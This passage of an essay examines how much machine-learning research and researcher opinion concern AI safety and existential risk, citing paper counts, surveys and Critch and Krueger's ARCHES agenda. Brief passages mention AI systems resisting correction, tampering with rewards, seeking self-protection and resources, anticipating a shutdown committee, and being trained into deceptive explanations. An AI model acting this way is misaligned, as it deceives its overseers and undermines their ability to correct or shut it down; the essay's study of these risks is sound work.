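The count also assigns each paper to one main topic, so if researchers examine a model's internal workings to detect lying, their paper may well count as interpretability even if they care mainly about deception.

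People work on the other topics for existential reasons too. Scalable oversight matters most if AI systems become much more able than the people who supervise them, and agent foundations is the sort of theory that MIRI pursued because it feared a catastrophe. Adding the papers on these two topics to the 28 gives 178, or 8% of the safety papers. Critch and Hay also listed interpretability among the areas that had begun to receive existential attention, and adding it brings the total to 939, or 43%. The share of all conference papers therefore ranges from 0.04% to about 1.4%, depending on which topics a reader regards as existential, and mostly on whether they include interpretability.

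The share could be higher than even the full 3.1% that Silva and Oduro classify as safety. Critch and Hay's list included robustness, much of which Silva and Oduro put under reliability. Other errors inflate the figure, since someone who tests whether a model can write malicious software may be worried only about ordinary crime.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) trace alignment research and model testing to a philosophy of existential risk, which they think has shaped what companies study, along with commercial incentives. Silva and Oduro, by contrast, leave alignment training out of their catastrophic-risk category and conclude that published safety research hardly addresses catastrophe. Alignment training could fit either reading, since some of its pioneers worried about extinction, and any company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow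 instructions.

A direct measure would have to rate how much each paper matters to existential risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* would ideally have included such a score, but left it out because language models were poor at making the judgement and people sometimes disagreed with each other.

### How the definition changes the answer

In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers had released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. For a while, this 2% was the best-known figure. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the Georgetown researchers used a definition of AI safety that went beyond existential risks.

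ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that aims to make AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas and most work on public policy. It also counts only harms that follow directly from what a system does, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not qualify. A paper on gender bias in translation software would qualify, but Critch and Krueger's agenda ordinarily would not, even though it discusses extinction throughout.

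ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then trained a classifier to label a large database of English-language research in the same way. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated this analysis for 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles. These were still about 2% of AI research, because the total had grown too.

ETO's *AI safety* has the newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations published 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives roughly 1.85 million articles, so safety would be about 3% of the total. Some of the increase from 2% may come from changes in the data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes better information on authors' employers and a revised classification of research fields.

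This broad definition gives a smaller share than Silva and Oduro's 6.4% for 2025, partly because they used a narrower body of research as their baseline. ETO's total includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, and few people who train models to read X-rays submit papers to NeurIPS. The two shares also cover different years.

A broad definition also makes the growth look slower. By ETO's count, the number of American safety articles grew 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 35% for American AI articles in general. That is much smaller than the increase at the conferences.

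Two studies can arrive at similar shares while counting mostly different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to filter the matches. They classed 2,874 papers, or 2.8%, as purely about safety. Silva and Oduro's figure for all six years is 3.1%.

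However, Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the other study's safety papers with their own labels and found that only 27% were labeled safety. Another 31% were labeled reliability, and 32% general machine learning. Some in that last group used safety vocabulary in a different sense, such as "conservative" in reinforcement learning, a way of training a system to act. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the matched papers kept their label. Researchers seem to share an idea of what counts as an ethics paper, but not of what counts as a safety paper.

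For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead read the papers themselves. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases for articles that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 articles this way and another 117 through the citations of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after discarding those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive, or were too specialised to offer general lessons.

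They then sorted the papers into eight groups by the type of risk each one addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. It also included a few papers that discussed existential risk directly, mostly theoretical arguments about superintelligent systems.

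Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's evidence supports their conclusion that AI safety is much wider than existential risk. Their proportions are less informative, because "robust" is the usual statistical word for a method that tolerates outliers, so a search for it will find many papers about outliers. The search also came before most of the recent growth. In Silva and Oduro's data, 85% of the safety papers appeared in 2024 and 2025.

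The highest share comes from Strauss and colleagues, who classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability. Their definition includes policy, bias and any work that makes a model more reliable, before or after its release. They considered only papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from five leading companies and six American universities. These choices are reasonable for a study of what the leading institutions publish, but the 12.5% is weak evidence about machine learning as a whole.

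| Count | Collection | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | Systems working as intended, including robustness and bias | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Alignment, robustness and explainability, excluding papers that also match ethics terms | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Highly capable systems and catastrophic risk | 3.1% |
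| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier systems and misalignment | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI at eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability throughout a product's life | 12.5% |

### Which institutions publish safety research

The ranking of institutions also depends on the definition. In ETO's broad count for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. Microsoft has 326, or 7% of its AI articles, and IBM has 241, or 9%. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten most prolific companies, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. This is a plausible ranking of work on making products dependable, but it would be a very poor measure of concern about extinction.

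In the same data, about 4.5% of American AI articles concern safety, compared with 1.5% of Chinese ones. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figure covers only research that reaches an English-speaking audience.

Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities. They divided each joint paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The universities produced more papers overall, but other researchers cited the companies' work far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities.

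The LessWrong count gives the best clue to motive. Its creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) in 120 papers and the next most frequently thanked philanthropic funder in 10.

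In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link of this kind. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could retrieve (16%) had one. The listed organisations were publishing far more than before, but most of the growth came from people with no visible connection to them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* estimates that the search missed around 10% of the affiliations, too few to change this conclusion.

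Many of these organisations exist because their founders or donors worry about extinction, so their share of the papers is rough evidence of motive. It is rough because the list includes companies with commercial reasons to study safety, and researchers elsewhere may also worry a great deal about extinction. Still, if researchers at these organisations are more likely than others to have existential attention, that attention has grown more slowly than the number of safety papers.

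### What the conferences leave out

Conference counts leave out a lot of safety research, and the omissions affect some topics more than others. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The conferences in the LessWrong count accepted 20–30% of submissions, so that count leaves out most of what researchers submitted in any one year. Both counts also omit forum posts, which include much of the writing by the people most worried about extinction.

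Company research is especially hard to count. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large open research database they used, so they collected the company's work from its website. They still left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks.

The 11 conference papers on dangerous-capability evaluations are a poor measure of how much of this testing goes on. The leading companies' safety policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the companies test their models for these dangers, and they report many of the results in system cards rather than in conference papers.

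Some of the work never becomes public. ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never write up their research, and that nobody knows how much unpublished research exists. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building products probably contributed.

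Adding the missing sources would create other problems. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because authors often post a paper online while a conference is considering it, so the same work could be counted twice. Company websites are hard to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published on their sites. It cautions against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because DeepMind's site has an index of papers while theirs feature selected blog posts on the front page. A company can raise its apparent share of safety research just by choosing what to feature.

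## What AI researchers say when asked about existential risk

Researchers often leave their fears out of their papers, so several groups have asked them directly. Two of the best-known results seem to contradict each other. In December 2024, about half of the researchers in one survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something nearly as bad. Six months earlier, another team asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk.

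### Asking for a probability

The 10% answers come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median probability | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
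| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (extremely bad outcome) | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% (extremely bad outcome) | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (extremely bad outcome; also extinction or disempowerment) | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) | 72% |

The probabilities come from two different questions. For the older one, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers, researchers suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. In 2016 the median answer (half of the researchers gave more, half less) was 5% for extremely bad and 20% for extremely good.

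The newer question asks for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, which is close to existential risk in the broad sense. In 2023 the median answer was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

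Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey, reports that the median then doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median can stay at 5% until slightly more than half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2024, 51% said 10% or more.

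AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Support for more safety research rose a great deal after 2016, when 12% of researchers wanted less of it. Most of the rise seems to have come before the public warnings of 2023, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers were in favour. But it defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher concerned only with preventing car crashes could agree.

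Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily want slower progress. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey split almost evenly on which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed.

### Asking what worries people most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other concerns. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts series.

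The team, based at University College London (UCL), collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024, they invited a random 99,516 of these people to respond, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

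The team sorted the answers by hand because software for finding topics had proved unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the group then refined into 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

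The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and poor public understanding of AI (5.4%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%. The answers were spread over so many categories that even the most common worry was mentioned only about three times as often as existential risk.

The 3.4% also depends on how the coders divided the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0% of answers) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The UCL study counts that as disempowerment, but a severe and permanent case would be equivalent to extinction under the AI Impacts question. The three categories together make up at most 8.4% of answers, and probably less, since some answers may be in more than one category and some worries about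 alignment are about ordinary decisions. That is still a small minority, though it could be more than twice the share in the headlines.

About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### How both results can be true

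Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability of extinction and name the one thing that worries them most. For the probability, 45 say 1%, 30 say 5%, 22 say 10% and three say 50%, so the median is 5%. All 100 also think it 90% likely that criminals will use AI for large-scale fraud within a few years. The three who said 50% name extinction as their main worry. The other 97 name fraud, job losses or something else they expect to see soon, which doesn't contradict the probabilities they gave for extinction.

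If these 100 imaginary researchers ranked their worries by probability times harm, all of them would name extinction. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fraud. But real people rarely choose their worries this way. They give more weight to things that are close, familiar or likely. Many researchers who answer "5%" may also not believe it in the way they believe that fraud is coming.

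The 2024 AI Impacts survey supports the idea that the two results are compatible. The same researchers also rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in a powerful AI system with badly set goals. So misinformation also ranked well above loss of control in a survey known for its extinction numbers. Yet nearly half were seriously concerned about loss of control, which hardly anyone in the UCL survey named first.

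A third group of experts also answered both kinds of question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds in late 2025, and they saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. When they each chose their top three concerns, however, no more than 26.8% of them chose any one risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These results show how people can consider a danger quite likely and still leave it off a short list. The panel included policy specialists, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so its probabilities are not estimates of existential risk.

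O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure does correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is not evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart.

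The extinction question has a similar problem. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. About half got the general question, a quarter got one restricted to the next hundred years, and a quarter got one on whether humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the disaster. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general question. Perhaps a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Wording alone can produce a difference between 5% and 10%, which is another reason to be cautious about the doubling in 2024.

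Some critics suspect that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the researchers prompted them differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply to the idea that people are rounding up, but it is less convincing against the possibility that many have no settled estimate and choose a number that sounds small but not dismissive.

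AI Impacts treats the answers as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. It argues that they are still informative because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A true median of 3% would counter that claim almost as well as one of 12%.

### Who answers, and who gets asked

Most people invited to these surveys did not reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

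AI Impacts took several precautions to avoid putting sceptics off its survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid respondents, many of whom got $50. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject of extinction were driving sceptics away, more people should have left when they reached it.

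The survey asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong concern about extinction, yet their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts concludes that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the result. This seems right, and the comparison is the best evidence for it. However, it does not cover researchers who have thought about the subject, find it ridiculous and ignore such surveys. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts doubts that there are so many.

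In 2024, 51% of 1,489 people, or about 760 researchers, gave a probability of at least 10%. In the worst case, if none of the others invited would have said the same, the true share would be about 4%. There is no reason to believe anything so extreme, but with a 10% response rate, ruling it out requires the kind of indirect evidence AI Impacts collected.

Known differences between groups don't all skew survey results in the same direction. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of disaster than others did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

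The UCL survey is more exposed to self-selection bias. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, and the 4,260 responses the team analysed are 4.3% of the invitations. Respondents were not paid. AI Impacts criticises the team for reporting no effort to measure or reduce this bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. It isn't obvious which way the bias would go, because a survey about AI and society could attract people worried about discrimination or jobs as easily as people worried about extinction.

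An entirely self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people attending an event at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%.

The surveys also define an AI researcher differently. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at any of five selective conferences or in one leading journal. The UCL team included anyone who had posted a paper in any of four AI categories, among them scientists who apply AI to other fields and social scientists who study it. A biologist who uses AI to classify cells has good reason to worry about wrong results but less reason to have considered whether people could lose control of superhuman systems. This may explain part of the difference between the surveys' results, though 75% of the UCL respondents said their jobs mostly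 involved AI.

Neither survey gives extra weight to people with more influence over the technology, so a doctoral student counts as much as the head of a team training a leading model. The 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Respondents in industry and academia gave similar answers where the teams compared them. In 2023 the median probability was at least 5% in both groups, and Karanam reports that the 3% was much the same in both. But "industry" covers far more than the handful of companies at the frontier.

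The larger surveys also came before the events of 2026. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey 21 months before its publication, and no large survey of researchers has replaced it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Sandle's report that more than half of researchers want to slow or stop frontier development seems to be based on this poll. If so, the figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the 103 were a random sample, which is doubtful.

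### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

Many respondents did not know the terms used in AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, or knew only the name. Those who knew such ideas well were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

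Overall, familiarity with instrumental convergence is only weakly related to views on catastrophic risks. Its correlation with the belief that these risks are overstated was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the differences in that belief (the square of the correlation). Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

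Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The figures fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if concern led people to read about safety, and about as well if something else caused both. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and many took those jobs because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. In a sample of 111, about ten people with such different answers could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. The terms also come mostly from a community that worries about extinction, so knowing them may be a sign of having friends in it.

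Field's survey included an experiment on whether knowledge produces concern. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and compared their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. The result does not support the idea that knowledge produces concern, though people learn little about a field from a few minutes' reading.

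### From opinions to daily work

Researchers can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI without having considered it before being surveyed, so having an opinion about extinction is not the same as existential attention. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. Some of those who had thought "very little" could not remember ever thinking about the social impacts of such machines.

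The question about how much respondents had already thought about the subject is a better guide to their attention than the probability they gave. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Even this option includes more than existential attention, since someone can be very interested in how superhuman machines would affect employment and never connect those effects with their own experiments.

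Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is also weak evidence that they consider the effect of their own work. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Some presumably thought that someone in the profession should look into the risks, without having to do so themselves.

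The UCL answers suggest why worry may not lead researchers to reconsider their own work. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system leaves the laboratory. Someone who believes the danger comes from users has little reason to choose a different research project. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. But two-thirds of the same researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts, so many of them don't accept that division when asked directly.

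Interviews can reveal more about what researchers consider in their work, but their samples are small and hand-picked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be correct. The samples are too different to show a trend, and the academics interviewed in 2025 were still more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who are closer to the work in question.

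The non-profit Palisade Research later published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. This is existential attention in the full sense, because he connects the danger to his own work and his decision to stay. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, with too many from safety teams. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her too, since an AI company pays her salary.

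## How to judge a research area by its effect on human survival

Researchers who believe, as Neel Nanda does, that their work directly reduces the risk of extinction have to predict who will use a result, what those people will build with it, and whether society can cope with what they build. Critch and Krueger worked through these questions for 29 research directions in their 2020 agenda, ARCHES, using a method they called "highly rudimentary". Five months later, Critch went further on his own and gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten.

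### Which AI systems could threaten survival

Critch and Krueger start by describing the kind of AI that people would have reason to fear. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed that they should. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it.

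A prepotent system need not be generally intelligent. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system might replicate and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene. Another might outperform the world's scientists and engineers combined, or persuade nations to give up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger avoid the word "superintelligence" because any one of these abilities could be enough to make a system prepotent.

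Critch and Krueger link prepotence to extinction through what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it unlivable for people, so a prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably kill everyone. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment, a much narrower meaning than usual.

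Critch and Krueger's argument resembles the inference that Ben Garfinkel criticised, from most possible designs to the one people choose, but they limit their conclusion to systems that nobody has tried to make safe. They don't say how much effort would be enough, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is about that question.

They then list the ways people could end up deploying such a system. Perhaps no single team is responsible. For example, one group might run an AI system that manages machine-learning projects, and another might publish an algorithm that happens to give it the ability it lacked. If one team is responsible, it may fail to notice that the system is prepotent or misaligned. It may know both and lose the system through accident or theft. Or it may deploy the system on purpose, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

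These mistakes are more likely if developers race each other, if machines run an economy that no longer needs people, if people grow weaker because machines do everything for them, or if public discussion of the danger becomes too poor to be useful. Critch and Krueger use the whole list of mistakes and conditions to state what each research direction is for, replacing "this could help with safety" with a claim about a particular mistake.

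### From one person and one system to many

Critch and Krueger treat every use of AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to a machine. They therefore don't have to decide whether an AI system has goals of its own, and responsibility stays with people. They sort research by how many parties are on each side of the delegation. A company counts as one party if it is organised well enough to act like a single person.

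| Who delegates to what | Directions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution to one AI system | 12 | Learning what a user wants |
| One person or institution to several AI systems | 8 | Arranging AI systems in a hierarchy that people supervise |
| Several people or institutions to one AI system | 5 | Letting an oversight committee talk without the system listening in |
| Several people or institutions to several AI systems | 4 | Protecting safe systems from hackers who would reprogram them |

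Delegation requires three human abilities, which Critch and Krueger illustrate with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee Bob. Alice needs some understanding of how Bob works and what he can do (comprehension). She has to explain what she wants in a way he will understand (instruction). If he starts behaving erratically, she needs to be able to cancel his building pass (control). With AI, control means keeping or regaining command of a situation after comprehension and instruction have failed, usually by shutting the system down. Shutting a system down can be difficult even if it doesn't resist. For example, nobody owns the internet, so nobody has a legitimate way to switch it off.

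Critch and Krueger argue that researchers should study more than the case of one person and one machine, even though it is still unsolved, because that case won't last. Once someone can delegate safely to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may quarrel about how to use it and will have good reasons to sell copies, and rivals will imitate it. Critch and Krueger compare the result to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a stock-market plunge that they trace to competing traders' algorithms.

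Critch and Krueger also give the case for optimism. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Perhaps people will coordinate just as well on powerful AI, without new technical tools. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether this will happen, but they think it wise to prepare solutions for the harder case before anyone needs them.

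A discovery about one person and one machine can therefore help other researchers understand more complicated cases, but it can also do unplanned harm if companies build it into products before anyone understands those cases. Much of Critch's later scoring relies on this distinction between a discovery's value as knowledge and its effects in products. Even so, 20 of the 29 directions concern a single person or institution, presumably because most of the existing research did too.

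### Transparency, step by step

Critch and Krueger discuss each research direction in up to five steps: an analogy from human life, a scenario in which the research prevents a disaster, its uses for other directions, existing work to build on, and possible side effects. Their first direction is transparency and explainability. Transparency is the ability to inspect a system's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to say which factors a decision depended on. People sometimes call the two together interpretability.

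Such research is needed because AI systems can fail in strange ways. In one experiment, a network classified small images with 86% accuracy, but changing a single pixel was enough to make it misclassify about 68% of them, with an average confidence of 73% in its wrong answers. Other researchers made a toy turtle that a leading image classifier classified as a rifle from almost every angle. People understand each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and that doesn't work with a system that makes mistakes like these.

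Transparency in AI is similar to bookkeeping in business. Governments require businesses to keep records, which makes it harder to spend money on crimes without anyone noticing. An AI system could be required to keep similar internal records, so that inspectors could detect a harmful line of reasoning before the system acted on it.

In the scenario, a team has to decide whether to deploy a powerful system that will act too fast for people to supervise at all times. If the team's members can see how the system works, they may discover before deployment that it is prepotent or misaligned, which addresses two of the mistakes on the list. Transparency could also help prevent a third, the accidental or unauthorised release of a dangerous system, because developers could inspect the AI-based security software that guards it.

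Critch and Krueger skip the step on other uses here, but they describe one such use under a later research direction. Members of a committee that oversees an AI system may be afraid to propose shutting it down if the system could find out and take precautions. With better transparency, they could check whether the system was working out what they had said in private.

The existing work included tools for visualising what happens inside a neural network. Another method explained a single decision by finding the few features of the input that, if altered slightly, would change the output most. Researchers had also taught networks to explain their decisions in ordinary language, but the explanations did not always match how the network had reached the decision. Critch and Krueger consider this dangerous because if developers reward a system for explanations that people find convincing, they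 are training it to deceive people about its mistakes.

The last step is to consider side effects. Tools that let engineers see inside their systems also let them build more complicated ones. If those tools stop working just as systems approach prepotence, people will have reached that point sooner and without a way to inspect what they have built. Critch and Krueger add dangers that apply to every research direction involving one person and one machine, such as a false sense of security. People can turn off a simple machine if it goes wrong, but they can't safely do the same with one that runs a country's food distribution.

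The method ends without an overall verdict. A reader who applies every step to transparency will find several ways it could help and at least one way it could make things much worse, but will have no way to weigh them against each other. Critch and Krueger explicitly say that they don't rank the research directions. They even include two that conflict, since one aims to hide a committee's discussions from an AI system and the next aims to help the system predict them.

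Still, the steps are useful. Most researchers could write a sentence on how their work might help humanity, but far fewer would consider that their tool might work on every system except the one that matters for human survival.

### Critch's marks for ten areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (November 2020) scored areas in which groups of people already worked and published, which ARCHES had avoided doing. He wrote that he had given essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement.

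Critch gave each area three kinds of mark, all out of 10. Helpfulness depends on what people are likely to do with the results, including people who have no interest in safety. Educational value is how much someone worried about extinction would learn by studying the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed. He estimated neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

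| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
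| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

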